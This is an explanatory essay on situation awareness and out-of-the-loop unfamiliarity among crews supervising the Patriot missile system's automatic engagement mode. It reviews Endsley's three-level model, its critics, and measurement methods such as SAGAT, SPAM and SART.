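# Situation awareness and out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity under automated engagement

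## What does a crew do when a weapon system engages automatically?

Situation awareness means perceiving the elements that matter in a situation as it unfolds, understanding them and projecting what they will do next. Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is the weakening of that awareness when automation runs a process and the person who used to run it mostly watches. That person knows less about the system's state, and intervenes later and less effectively when something goes wrong. Much of the research grew out of aviation, where pilots monitor autopilots. In air defense, the automated process ends with a missile launch, and the crew may have very little time to intervene.

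The U.S. Army's Patriot, a ground-based missile system first fielded in January 1984, can engage targets automatically. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) counts it among the first U.S. tactical systems to apply lethal force in combat with little direct human oversight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had known Patriot since the late 1970s. He calls his account mostly personal, and he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since at least 1992, so he judges the Army as a participant in the dispute.

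### One engagement, step by step

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control van called the engagement control station. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) describes a crew of three in that station: a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a network switch operator who handles communications. Only the officer and the assistant work directly with the automated fire control. At battalion level, a tactical director and an assistant coordinate several batteries from a second station, the Information and Coordination Central, and have a limited ability to affect an individual battery's system remotely. An Air Force controlling authority is above them. Hawley writes that, as of 2017, the Air Force held engagement authority for every Patriot shot, a restriction that dates from the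 shootdowns of two friendly aircraft in 2003.

An engagement starts when the radar detects an object and classifies it as, for example, an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile. This step is automatic in both of Patriot's operating modes. The crew adds outside information and context that the radar lacks, and tries to establish whose object it is. Since 2003, the Army has taught trainees to query the system to confirm or reject its classification, because the classification is sometimes wrong.

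The crew next assesses whether the object is hostile and a valid target. To do this, they need to understand the whole situation and apply the rules of engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the system waits for them to finish this assessment before engaging. In automatic mode, they can still make the assessment, but the system does not wait for them to finish.

In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire until an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it will fire unless an operator halts it. The radar, displays and crew are the same in both modes. If an operator does nothing because they are distracted or still trying to work out what a track is, the system will fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

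After launch, the missile maneuvers to its target, and an operator can still abort it in flight. This is a last chance to correct a mistake, but it helps only if the crew notices the mistake in the few moments available.

In automatic mode, the crew still watches the system, checks its classifications, stops engagements that look wrong and takes back control when the situation requires it. The crew no longer has to start each engagement, a step that used to force someone to look at each target first.

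### From operator to supervisor

When a weapon system engages automatically, its crew does what engineers call supervisory control. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for Army commanders and system designers, takes the concept from Thomas Sheridan, who originated it. In supervisory control, a person sets the goals and handles the higher-level tasks while a computer directs the process from moment to moment. The person receives information from the computer and gives it instructions, but does not control the process directly.

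In manual control, the older arrangement, the operator moves the controls and sees the result directly or on an instrument. Antiaircraft gun crews worked this way, finding targets by eye and ear and firing on whatever threatened them. There is a continuum between this kind of control and full automation, and a supervisor may still need to return to direct control in particular situations.

Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, which makes it difficult to steer from the ground, so Sheridan proposed dividing the control intelligence between the people on the ground and the machine on board. A Patriot crew sits close to its weapon and has no such signal delay, but when a ballistic missile is inbound, the delay that matters is the time the crew takes to respond.

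Under this arrangement, according to Sheridan, the human still plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from what happened. Drzymala and colleagues adapted the concept to air defense. In their version, the supervisor has to understand how the mission, the system's settings and his own role fit together, set up the system accordingly, read its data correctly, respond, and adapt to new conditions. A fair part of that work comes before any target appears.

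They also interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight possible problems by how much each could harm a mission. They ranked an incomplete understanding of how the system works as the most harmful, with a mean score of 6.9 out of 8. Difficulty taking in and combining the critical information needed for situation awareness came next, at 5.6. Automation bias, which means accepting the system's recommendations without critical thought, scored only 3.0, although the warrant officers who serve as the system's tacticians and technicians worried about it more than others did. These are opinions from small groups and do not directly measure performance. Poor understanding of the system is also a different problem from trusting it too much, though it can easily lead to it.

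Sheridan also broke automation into ten steps, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce in adapted form:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then necessarily informs the human.
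8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It does everything by itself and ignores the human.

Hawley and colleagues don't assign step numbers to Patriot's modes, but the wording of the steps makes the modes fairly easy to place. Semi-automatic mode is step 5 and automatic mode is step 6, which is a small change on paper.

In practice it can be a larger one, because step 6 assumes that the crew can use the veto. If the engagement ends before an operator can judge whether the computer is right, the crew is in effect at step 7, where it learns of a launch it had no chance to veto. Hawley is harsher, arguing that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated, however its manual describes it. On that view, the step depends on the crew's training and the time available as well as on the mode selected.

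Step 5 may also hold less human control than it appears to. In the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a panel that applied the same ten steps to air traffic control pointed out that they best describe the choosing of actions. Gathering and sorting information is a separate process, which designers can automate to a different degree. Patriot automates a good deal of it in both modes. An operator in semi-automatic mode who approves an engagement is therefore approving a choice that rests on the machine's classification, unless he has checked it. (Later researchers built other scales of levels for use in experiments, but Sheridan's is enough to locate the two modes.)

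### How crews came to use automatic mode

Patriot in semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than its predecessor, the Hawk missile system. But an engineer at a prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the engagement logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard needed a go-ahead to begin, and then the computer controlled most of the battle. This was reasonable for a weapon meant to meet a nuclear salvo at the edge of space, where nobody expected to be careful. Patriot operates in lower, more cluttered airspace, where misclassification is much more likely.

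Early studies that Hawley worked on found Patriot's engagement algorithms too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft because they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army therefore told units in its first guidance not to use automatic mode. The National Research Council panel later reached a similar rule for air traffic control, that decision-making should stay at the lower levels of automation when a task involves much uncertainty and risk.

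Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and crews used the system against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley argues that the details of such an engagement are too complex, and the time too short, for a human to take part in each step. A large salvo can also overwhelm operators who insist on handling every target, and there is often too little time to ask the Air Force for permission to engage.

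Hawley declines to judge how well Patriot did against the Scuds. The Army believed it had done very well, and he thinks this belief led to complacency and then to unwarranted reliance on automatic mode. He accepts that some attacks require automatic mode, but he objects to how it works once a crew has switched it on. He also warns about operators who trust the automation too little, as well as those who trust it too much.

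He makes this objection when he says that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, meaning that it has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the engagement logic while it is running. A crew can halt an engagement or take the work back from the computer, but it has few other options. In Sheridan's terms, a human and a computer share control when they handle different parts of the job at the same time, and trade control when one takes over from the other. Switching Patriot's mode trades control of nearly the whole job at once.

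In 2005, Hawley and his coauthors had described the two modes more favorably, as a limited form of progressive assistance, in which the operator chooses how much help to take, though there were only two settings. Events in Iraq in 2003 support the later description. After the first shootdown, commanders who wanted a second look before firing had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could remain in automatic mode without being able to shoot. They had to improvise this control because the engagement logic did not offer a suitable point at which to intervene.

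### Two losses on different clocks

Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervisory control into two broad kinds: loss of situation awareness and skill decay. The two have different causes and develop over different timescales, but they are easy to confuse because both lead a crew to intervene badly.

A crew can lose situation awareness within a single watch. The 2005 primer cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people struggle to keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little is happening. When something abnormal occurs, the operator notices it late and needs time to get back into the loop. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, described the job in a 2004 email as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley interprets the minute of panic as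 the crew rushing to rebuild its picture of the situation in time to act.

Operators lose skill more slowly, over months of little hands-on practice. Hawley and colleagues call this a longer-term consequence and give no figures for it. They compare the operators to pilots who rely heavily on automated flight control. Crew coordination can decline in the same way, because automation gives crew members fewer reasons to talk to each other.

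The primer recommends regular simulator sessions for lost proficiency, but these alone do not keep a crew attentive during a quiet night, and even an expert who has just trained can lose track of what is on the screen. A crew that has followed every track carefully may still be out of practice at fighting the battle manually.

The effects of degraded skills and reduced situation awareness add up. The National Research Council panel reasoned that a controller with both will take longer to recover from a failure. Safety then depends on the margin between the time needed to recover and the time available. The panel called its curve of recovery time against level of automation plausible but hypothetical. It also noted that automation can sometimes raise awareness, through a display that integrates information well or a lighter workload.

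Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" in a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which mentioned the possibility of leaving the controller out and letting the computer direct the planes. In their account, Mica Endsley first formalized the concept in the 1990s, in papers with Esin Kiris and with David Kaber. Endsley's term, the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", refers to the handicap operators face when automation fails and they must take over by hand. It includes lost skill as well as lost awareness.

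"Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" is a term used by the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who ran experiments with Colin Kessel on pilots and automatic control in the late 1970s. It is hard to establish when he first used it. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens applies it to a failure of awareness in which people either stop watching the process and miss a fault, or see the fault but do not understand what the automation is doing. His term is narrower than Endsley's and concerns problems that arise over a short period. Army reports use "out-of-the-loop familiarity" for the same problem, although the problem is a lack of familiarity.

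Merat and colleagues, a working group of human-factors researchers from three continents, disagreed fundamentally about how to define the loop. Some writers count a driver as out of the loop once he gives up physical control, others only once he stops monitoring. The group concluded that researchers should separate the situation that puts someone out of the loop from its effects on performance. A Patriot operator in automatic mode has given up moment-to-moment control of the engagement, however closely he watches, but researchers need to measure how much unfamiliarity results.

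## What is situation awareness, and where did the idea come from?

To measure how unfamiliar a crew has become with its own engagement, researchers need to describe what an operator knows at a given moment, and most use the concept of situation awareness. Fighter pilots used the phrase first, to mean roughly who saw the fight better. Engineers and psychologists defined it in the 1980s and built a theory around it in the 1990s, and they still disagree about how much it explains.

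### The enemy nobody saw

Pilots in the Second World War described a lack of situation awareness without using the term. Watts (1996) collected some of their estimates in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*. Mark Hubbard, who flew escort missions over northern Europe, wrote that 90 percent of the fighter pilots who were shot down never saw their attacker. Erich Hartmann, who scored 352 kills for Germany, was sure that 80 percent of his victims did not know he was there until he opened fire.

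Analysts on a project called Red Baron reconstructed about 600 air-to-air engagements that American fighter crews fought in the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1973. More than 80 percent of the crews who lost their aircraft, on either side, never knew of the attack or learned of it too late to defend themselves. By 1975, instructors at Topgun, the U.S. Navy's fighter school, had broken down the American losses further. They found that 55 to 60 percent of the crews had not seen the attacker until after its weapon hit, and another 25 percent had seen it too late to react. American fighter crews came to call this kind of failure a breakdown of "situation awareness", or SA.

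Watts concludes that a deficit of SA was the root cause of about four in five losses. The figures don't quite support that, because they cover only the crews who lost. Other crews may have survived with an unseen enemy behind them. Without a count of those cases, we can't tell how much being unaware raised the risk.

Mock combat allowed a fairer comparison, since analysts could study both winners and losers. ACEVAL, a test over Nevada in the late 1970s, set F-15s and F-14s against smaller F-5Es in 360 valid engagements. Lieutenant Colonel "Shad" Dvorchak, who helped analyze the data, concluded that human interactions had mattered five times as much as variables such as the ratio of forces. The test's planners had assumed that equipment quality would mostly decide the outcome once fighters could shoot radar-guided missiles from beyond visual range.

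A simulator test of the AMRAAM, a new radar-guided missile, began in 1981 with crews from operational units and a plan for over 1,200 engagements. The missile helped the side that carried it, but the analysts named situation awareness as the most important single factor in who won. Watts, who had argued in print for the human factor as early as 1977, does not explain how they scored awareness. If they judged it partly by who stayed out of the enemy's missile range, they were partly measuring the outcome itself, which makes the finding less impressive than it sounds.

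### How old is the phrase?

Popular accounts go back much further, to the First World War. Wikipedia's article *Situation awareness*, in a copy archived in 2009, traces the term itself to that war. It cites Press (1986), *Situation Awareness: Let's Get Serious about the Clue-Bird*, an unpublished manuscript that few readers can have checked. HistoryNet credits the German ace Oswald Boelcke, who died in 1916, with situational awareness, but the label is a modern analyst's.

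The Wikipedia article also says that American aircrew coined the term on their return from Korea and Vietnam, citing a 2004 edition of Watts. In the 1996 edition, Watts does not date the phrase to either war. He traces an appreciation of the idea to a 1974 briefing by John Boyd, the Air Force colonel who described combat as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. By 1988 some Air Force pilots were treating SA as the "orient" step of Boyd's loop.

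The dated uses of the term "situation awareness" come from the late 1970s and the 1980s. Lloyd Hitchcock, a human-factors consultant, cites a 1978 description of situation awareness as a "sixth sense". The AMRAAM analysts were using the term by the mid-1980s, and Albright (2014), a retired Air Force pilot, remembers first hearing it in 1984, when fighter pilots at an officers' school told one another to keep their SA going. Boelcke and his contemporaries surely valued seeing the enemy first, but no good evidence shows that they used this term for it. The phrase looks like American fighter slang from the 1970s, or perhaps a little earlier.

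### From slang to a definition

Cockpit designers wanted to know whether one display left a pilot better informed than another, so they needed a definition of situation awareness (SA) rather than slang. A February 1985 briefing on the AMRAAM test defined SA as "the perception of the whole picture", including both the location and the likely future activity of friendly and enemy forces.

Mica Endsley was then working on cockpits at the aircraft maker Northrop. Her 1988 conference paper, *Design and Evaluation for Situation Awareness Enhancement*, gave the three-part definition that researchers still use: perceiving the elements "within a volume of time and space", understanding them, and projecting their future state. The 1985 wording already included perception and projection. Endsley added understanding as an explicit step between them, and worded the definition so that it could apply to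 a control room as easily as to a dogfight.

The same 1988 proceedings also contained a different theory of situation assessment, which a Routledge anthology reprints. Five years later, researchers at a conference in Orlando still had no agreed definition. In the conference proceedings, *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems*, edited by Gilson, Garland and Koonce, Hitchcock lists some of the candidates. One group called situation awareness a skill, others an up-to-the-minute cognizance, and others a pilot's knowledge of his surroundings in light of his mission. He also quotes Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who complained in 1991 that the term had become a "ubiquitous phrase" without consensus on its meaning.

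Endsley presented her theory at that conference and published it in full in 1995, as *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Wickens (2008), in *Situation Awareness*, credits her with consolidating a decade of existing research, which seems right, since few of the parts were new. Some pilots resented the result. The author of *Reclaiming Situational Awareness* (2019), a 20-year Air Force veteran, complains that the service's chief scientist turned something simple and useful into a talking point for academics in 1995. (Endsley did become the Air Force's chief scientist, but only in 2013.)

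### The 1995 model

Endsley's model divides awareness into three levels. At Level 1, a person perceives the relevant elements, such as an aircraft's position, speed and heading. At Level 2, he combines them and works out what they mean for his goals. At Level 3, he projects what the elements will do next. A novice can match an expert at Level 1, reading every number on the display correctly, and still understand little of the situation.

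Attention limits how much a person can perceive. A busy display shows more than anyone can look at in one glance, so people look at parts of it in turn and can miss changes elsewhere. Working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, limits how well they can understand what they perceive and predict what follows. Someone new to a task has to hold the separate facts there while combining them, comparing the result with what they were taught, and working out what will happen next, even as new facts arrive.

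Experienced people get around much of this by using long-term memory. A mental model is a person's internal picture of how a system works, used to interpret what the system shows and predict what it will do. Schemata are stored patterns of typical situations. When the facts resemble a schema, an expert recognizes the situation as a whole and understands with little effort what it means and how it usually develops. The schema also supplies default values for facts the expert has not checked. This is fast and usually right, but someone who picks the wrong schema gets a complete and convincing but false picture of the situation.

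An operator's goals determine which elements are relevant. An operator looking for ballistic missiles searches the display differently from one clearing friendly aircraft through, and interprets the same symbol differently. In Endsley's account, people alternate between this goal-driven search and a data-driven mode, in which something on the display catches their attention and leads them to change goals. They need both modes to notice unexpected events without losing their train of thought at every change on the display.

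Endsley uses "situation awareness" for a person's state of knowledge and "situation assessment" for the process of acquiring that knowledge. She also separates awareness from decision, which comes after it, and from performance, which comes after decision. Stress, workload, display design and the degree of automation can affect all of these, though whether automation lowers awareness is a question for experiments. The research report *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* cautions that people use the same term for the picture a pilot ought to have and the picture he does have, which is the one Endsley means.

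Watts gives a good example of why the separation matters. Some of the crews shot down over Vietnam saw the attacker in the last seconds. Their awareness was arguably excellent by then, but it came too late for them to do anything useful with it.

### One track, three errors

Suppose a Patriot battery is in automatic mode and its radar picks up a track 45 kilometers away, coming straight in at 300 meters per second. It will arrive in 150 seconds. It is descending, and it does not answer the coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. It is also flying just outside a corridor that planners have reserved for friendly jets on their way home from a strike. The track is one of those jets, with a damaged transponder, and the system has classified it as hostile. (The case is invented.)

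One operator is busy with a group of tracks in another sector. He sees the new symbol, its speed and the missing reply, but other symbols cover the edge of the corridor, and he doesn't notice how close the track is to it. This is a Level 1 error, and any conclusion he now draws will leave out the most important fact.

A more attentive operator sees everything, including the corridor. A fast, descending, silent aircraft could be an attacker, or a friend with a broken transponder who has drifted off his route. The friend is more likely at this time of day, because the strike is due back. But nearly all of this operator's training scenarios included missiles, so his nearest schema is a hostile one. He reads every value on the screen correctly and makes his error at Level 2.

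Suppose an operator gets that far and decides the track is probably a friend. He expects the pilot to turn into the corridor at its entry point, 30 kilometers from the battery. The jet is 15 kilometers from that point and will reach it in 50 seconds, so he decides to see whether it turns before he halts the engagement. But the system will launch in 20 seconds. He is right about the aircraft, but he has made a Level 3 error because he misjudged when his own weapon will fire.

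In all three cases the battery fires on a friendly aircraft, and an investigator could write "loss of situation awareness" in each report. The best practical argument for dividing situation awareness into levels is that the remedies have little in common. A clearer display of the corridor would help the operator who missed it, training that included damaged friendly aircraft would help the one who misread the track, and a countdown to launch would help the one who waited.

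An operator could also get all three levels right and still let the missile launch, because he misremembers the rules of engagement or freezes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator who never noticed the corridor could have spared the jet by doing nothing. The outcome alone is therefore weak evidence of what an operator knew.

### Does the concept explain anything?

John Flach, a psychologist, raised the best-known objection in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, which appeared in the same 1995 journal issue as Endsley's theory. He warned that investigators could reason in a circle, saying that an operator responded badly because he lost situation awareness, then citing the bad response as evidence that he had lost it. Flach was willing to keep the term as a name for something worth studying, but objected to treating it as a cause.

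In their foreword, Gilson and colleagues report that the Orlando participants attributed three accidents to loss of situational awareness: the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, the crash of Eastern Airlines Flight 401, and the 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner by the American cruiser USS Vincennes. These accidents have almost nothing in common except that people misunderstood what was happening, and that was already known. Hitchcock doubted that anyone in such an accident is ever without awareness, and argued that a faulty picture causes far more trouble than a missing one. If he is right, "loss" is misleading, and the useful question is which wrong picture the operator had and where he got it.

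Measuring awareness separately from performance avoids this circularity. An experimenter can stop a simulation, blank the screens, ask the operator what was on them, and check the answers. Hitchcock notes that Endsley had already found that such scores correlated with success in simulated air combat. The correlation could have been zero, so the link is not true by definition. But awareness may not have caused the success, because expertise could raise both.

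In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific concepts. They argued that situation awareness is a continuing diagnosis of the state of the world, so it can be checked against a ground truth. Choosing an action is different because it depends on values as well as facts.

Hitchcock had worried about this confidence in the experimenter's truth. He pointed out that even altitude can mean height above the ground or above the sea. A better question easily removes that ambiguity, but his concern holds for comprehension. There is a definite answer to whose aircraft a track is, but often none to how threatening it looked at the time, given what the crew could have known. In those cases, the "truth" is an expert's opinion. So the reply works well for Level 1 and for projections that events later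 confirm or refute, but less well for much of Level 2.

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel broadened the criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), using "folk model" to mean an everyday notion that passes for science. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking it into measurable parts, that no evidence could refute them, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. Australian Aviation's *Situational awareness*, written for pilots, makes the complaint more bluntly, calling such models neat stories told after the event that give no underlying reasons.

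Dekker and Hollnagel's criticisms apply less well to situation awareness than to complacency, their main example. Endsley's model divides situation awareness into levels with different causes and remedies, and experiments can refute claims about it, such as the claim that a certain display raises awareness. Their criticism that such terms are stretched too far is more convincing. The term has spread from dogfights to baby-sitting, an example Hitchcock offers seriously, and Endsley's definition is broad enough to allow this.

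In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley answered two decades of critics. Some of them had read her levels as a fixed sequence, with perception always first and projection always last. She replied that the levels rank how good someone's awareness is, and that people often work backward, using what they expect to decide where to look. The invented operator who waits for the jet to turn is doing this. Her answer is a fair account of what she meant, although the diagram in her 1995 article, with its boxes in a row, made the mistake easy to make.

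The defenders are hardly neutral, since Endsley was defending her own theory and Wickens wrote both the admiring review and part of the reply to the critics. Still, they have the stronger argument where someone has measured awareness independently. Flach's objection holds for an accident report that gives "loss of situation awareness" as its finding without further explanation.

### Whose awareness is it?

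Neville Stanton and colleagues raised a different objection in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (2006). They proposed that awareness belongs to a whole system of people and equipment. Each member, human or not, holds the part its task requires, and the right information has to reach the right member at the right moment. The parts need to be compatible, but Stanton and colleagues thought it a mistake to want everyone to share one picture, since people with different jobs need different ones.

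Similarly, a Patriot engagement may go well even if nobody has all the relevant information. The fire-control computer holds the track's speed and classification, operators at the battalion station may know that strike aircraft are returning to base, and the tactical control officer knows how his own crew is coping.

It can also go badly when every individual is well informed. In one four-against-four practice engagement during ACEVAL, the Blue side left two Red fighters unassigned, and all eight aircraft were "dead" within a minute and 52 seconds. Each Blue pilot may have known which fighter he was chasing. Dvorchak later reviewed about 140 of the four-against-four engagements and found none in which a side had divided up its targets perfectly.

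Endsley replies that a display holds data but doesn't understand it, so calling it aware only blurs the term. Her 1995 theory already covered teams. In it, each member needs the awareness their own duties require, and members need to share awareness only where their duties overlap. The two camps agree on this more than they seem to, because neither wants everyone to know everything.

It is hard to choose between Stanton's and Endsley's views on evidence alone, as an Air Force trial that Watts describes shows. Between 1993 and 1994, a squadron flew 20 F-15s with a data link that identified friends and enemies and showed each pilot which targets the others in the flight had chosen. Against similar fighters that had support from radar planes but no link, they won by four to one or better, and the pilots reported that their situation awareness had risen drastically. Stanton could say that the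 system's awareness had improved, and Endsley could say that the link had improved each pilot's awareness. Both descriptions fit the results, so the choice depends on what one wants to find out.

When automation fails, the operator who takes over acts on what he himself knows at that moment. Endsley's model describes that knowledge better, but Stanton's approach is better for finding out why some of it was missing. If the crew at the battalion station knew about the returning strike aircraft and never told the battery, an investigator who tested only the operator would find the gap in his knowledge but not the reason for it.

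## How is situation awareness measured?

Researchers conclude that automation lowers situation awareness when operators using it score lower on a test of awareness, so the conclusion is only as good as the test. If the scores partly reflect workload, automation can seem to change awareness when it has only changed how busy operators are. Interrupting the work to give the test may also change operators' awareness.

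Gilson and colleagues report that participants at the 1993 Orlando conference complained of having too little data to support their theories and no agreement on measures. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) describes much the same problem in trials of new equipment. A system under test must often maintain or improve its operators' situation awareness, but testers have no standard way to quantify it.

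*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, divides existing tools into probes, self-ratings, observer ratings and physiological measures. About two-thirds of the tools had been used with healthcare staff and only a quarter with pilots, so a large part of the evidence comes from fields far from air defense.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter first analyzes the job in detail to establish what an operator needs to know, then writes queries from that analysis. The operator works through a simulated mission. The simulation stops at a moment the operator cannot predict, the displays go blank, and the operator answers queries about the situation at that moment. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's records or, where the records aren't enough, against the answers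 of experts who know the whole scenario.

Suppose a radar operator works through ten simulated raids by hand and ten similar ones in automatic mode. Each simulation freezes once, and he answers six queries, two for each level of Endsley's model. These numbers are invented, and a real study would draw on a larger pool of queries so that he couldn't rehearse the answers.

| Level | Query | Correct by hand | Correct in automatic mode |
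|---|---|---|---|
| 1, perception | How many tracks were on the display? | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 1, perception | How high was the nearest track? | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| 2, understanding | Which tracks had strayed from their corridors? | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 2, understanding | Which track most threatened the site? | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 3, projection | Which track would come within range first? | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
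| 3, projection | Where would the fastest track be in a minute? | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The operator's Level 1 and Level 3 scores are the same in both modes, at 85 percent and 65 percent, but his Level 2 score falls from 75 percent to 40 percent in automatic mode. He still sees the tracks and can tell where they are heading, but he has largely stopped working out what they mean for the site he is defending. A display that marked tracks straying from the corridors might help him, and so might training that gave him a reason to keep assessing tracks the computer has already classified. Brighter symbols would not help much, because he already sees the tracks.

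Level 3 holds up in this example partly because he can answer both of its queries from speed and heading. If one of them had asked what the most threatening track would do next, that score would probably have fallen too. An experimenter who lumped all six queries together would report a fall from 75 to 63 percent and have no idea where it came from. (Twenty answers per level from one man are also too few to rely on, so a real study would test a group.)

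### Asking while the screen is on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the simulation running and the displays visible. The experimenter signals that a question is waiting, and the operator can put it off until he is ready. He then answers one question, such as which of two tracks will arrive first, and the experimenter records the answer and how long it took. Sometimes a confederate asks the question as part of the scenario, as a battalion officer might over the radio.

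Response time matters because an operator who can see the screen will usually get the answer right in the end. An operator who already knows the answer replies at once, one who only knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track of the situation has to search for it. SPAM therefore gives some credit for knowing where to find a fact, while SAGAT gives none.

### Asking operators to rate themselves

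The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which R. M. Taylor developed with aircrew, is much simpler. After the mission, the operator rates how heavily the situation demanded his attention (D), how much attention he had to give it (S, for supply), and how well he understood it (U). The usual score is

SA = U − (D − S).

An operator who rates his understanding at 5, the demand on his attention at 6 and his supply of attention at 4 scores 3 on SART. If automation cuts the demand to 2 and his other ratings stay the same, he scores 7, although he rates his understanding no higher. He might also supply less attention when there is less to do, which would lower the score. SART includes workload in the score by design, so it is an awkward tool for comparing manual with automated work.

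The questionnaire is still popular because it is cheap, takes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the task. Crews can also fill it in after a live exercise that can't be paused.

Observer ratings and physiological measures do not require questioning the operator. A trained observer can rate how aware someone appears to be, and in one small study of 14 infantry participants, these ratings rose and fell with SAGAT scores. But observers see only behavior, and in several of the scales hospitals use to rate teamwork and similar skills, raters agreed less about situation awareness than about the other categories.

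Eye trackers record where a person looks, which mostly relates to Level 1. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measure. Brain recordings are at an earlier stage. In *Physiological Measurement of Situation Awareness*, they distinguished active work from monitoring with 76 percent accuracy, but this is easier than measuring how much someone knows during either task. Monitoring also roughly halved awareness scores in that experiment.

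### How well the probes work

*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarizes a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley compared SAGAT with SPAM. She measured each method's sensitivity as the percentage of studies in which it detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between novices and experts or between two designs of automation. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5 percent across 152 studies, and SPAM's was 64 percent.

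Some of the SAGAT studies departed from the procedure by freezing the simulation only once or twice, asking questions only at the end, or combining all the queries into one score. In the 64 studies that followed the procedure and tested enough people, sensitivity rose to 94 percent. By subtraction, it was about 80 percent in the other 88.

These high figures are less informative than they look, because nobody had independent proof that the predicted differences existed, and journals are more willing to publish studies that find one. Analyzing queries separately also makes false positives more likely. If an experimenter tests six unrelated queries at the usual 5 percent threshold, at least one will show a false difference about a quarter of the time. Endsley was also comparing SAGAT, which she invented, with its main rival. Still, publication bias should inflate the figures for both methods,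 so it doesn't easily explain why SAGAT scored so much higher.

Endsley found that asking people quick questions during a simulation (SPAM) disrupted them more often than freezing it (SAGAT), contrary to what one would expect. Six of 15 SPAM studies showed harm to performance or a rise in workload, and none of the 11 SAGAT studies did. Other reviewers concluded that freezes are intrusive and may alter awareness, and one cites a construction study in which SPAM was less intrusive than SAGAT. Eleven studies is also a small sample. Even if each study had a one in five chance of finding harm, all eleven would find none about one time in twelve.

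There is much less evidence on reliability, meaning whether the method gives consistent results. One review looked at five SAGAT studies and found reliability evidence in only two, and that evidence was favorable but weak. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to different queries rise and fall together, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Researchers usually want at least 0.70. The low values are only weak evidence against SAGAT, because an operator can know a track's altitude but misjudge its intentions, and a good test should register both.

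, because an operator can know a track's altitude and misjudge its intentions, and a good test should register both.

### Do the scores predict performance?

Endsley reported that SAGAT scores predicted performance well. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to her use of statistical significance to score and select the published effects, which inflates the average.

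Suppose, for example, that the true correlation between awareness and performance is 0.3, and many teams each test 20 people. With samples that small, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. An analyst who keeps only the significant positive results will therefore get an average above 0.44, however many teams found smaller correlations. The same would happen even if the true correlation were close to zero, so this procedure cannot produce evidence against the theory.

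The objection concerns the size of the link between awareness and performance, and later work suggests that the link exists. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. We should expect roughly this from Endsley's theory, since it separates awareness from performance. In sport, where strength and speed also matter, one review found that SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance.

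### Does a blank screen only test memory?

The main objection to freezing is that it tests recall. Operators have displays so that they don't need to memorize what is on them. An operator who doesn't memorize a track's altitude because he can read it in half a second is using his attention sensibly, but he will fail the query. The screens also don't normally go blank when an operator takes over from automation, so finding a fact quickly may serve him as well as remembering it.

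Endsley replies that if SAGAT mainly tested memory, people with better working memory should score higher, and her meta-analysis found no support for such a link. This fits her account of expertise but answers only part of the objection, because operators who deliberately rely on the display instead of memorizing facts will be unable to report those facts, however good their memory is.

A better defense is that the objection applies mostly to Level 1. An operator can read an altitude off the screen but has to infer that a silent, descending aircraft is probably a friend with a broken transponder. An operator with 20 seconds before launch also has time to look up only a few facts, and needs some grasp of the situation to choose them.

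SPAM avoids the blank screen, but its questions can correct the lapses they are meant to detect, because an operator who had forgotten about corridors will check them when asked. SPAM scores also correlate with workload. Endsley argues that the method samples awareness selectively because operators can postpone a question until things are calmer. That is a problem for research on automation failures, which can occur when operators are busy. SAGAT looks like the better choice for studying a takeover that must happen within seconds, while SPAM's response times are more informative when the operator has time to look around.

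### Feeling aware

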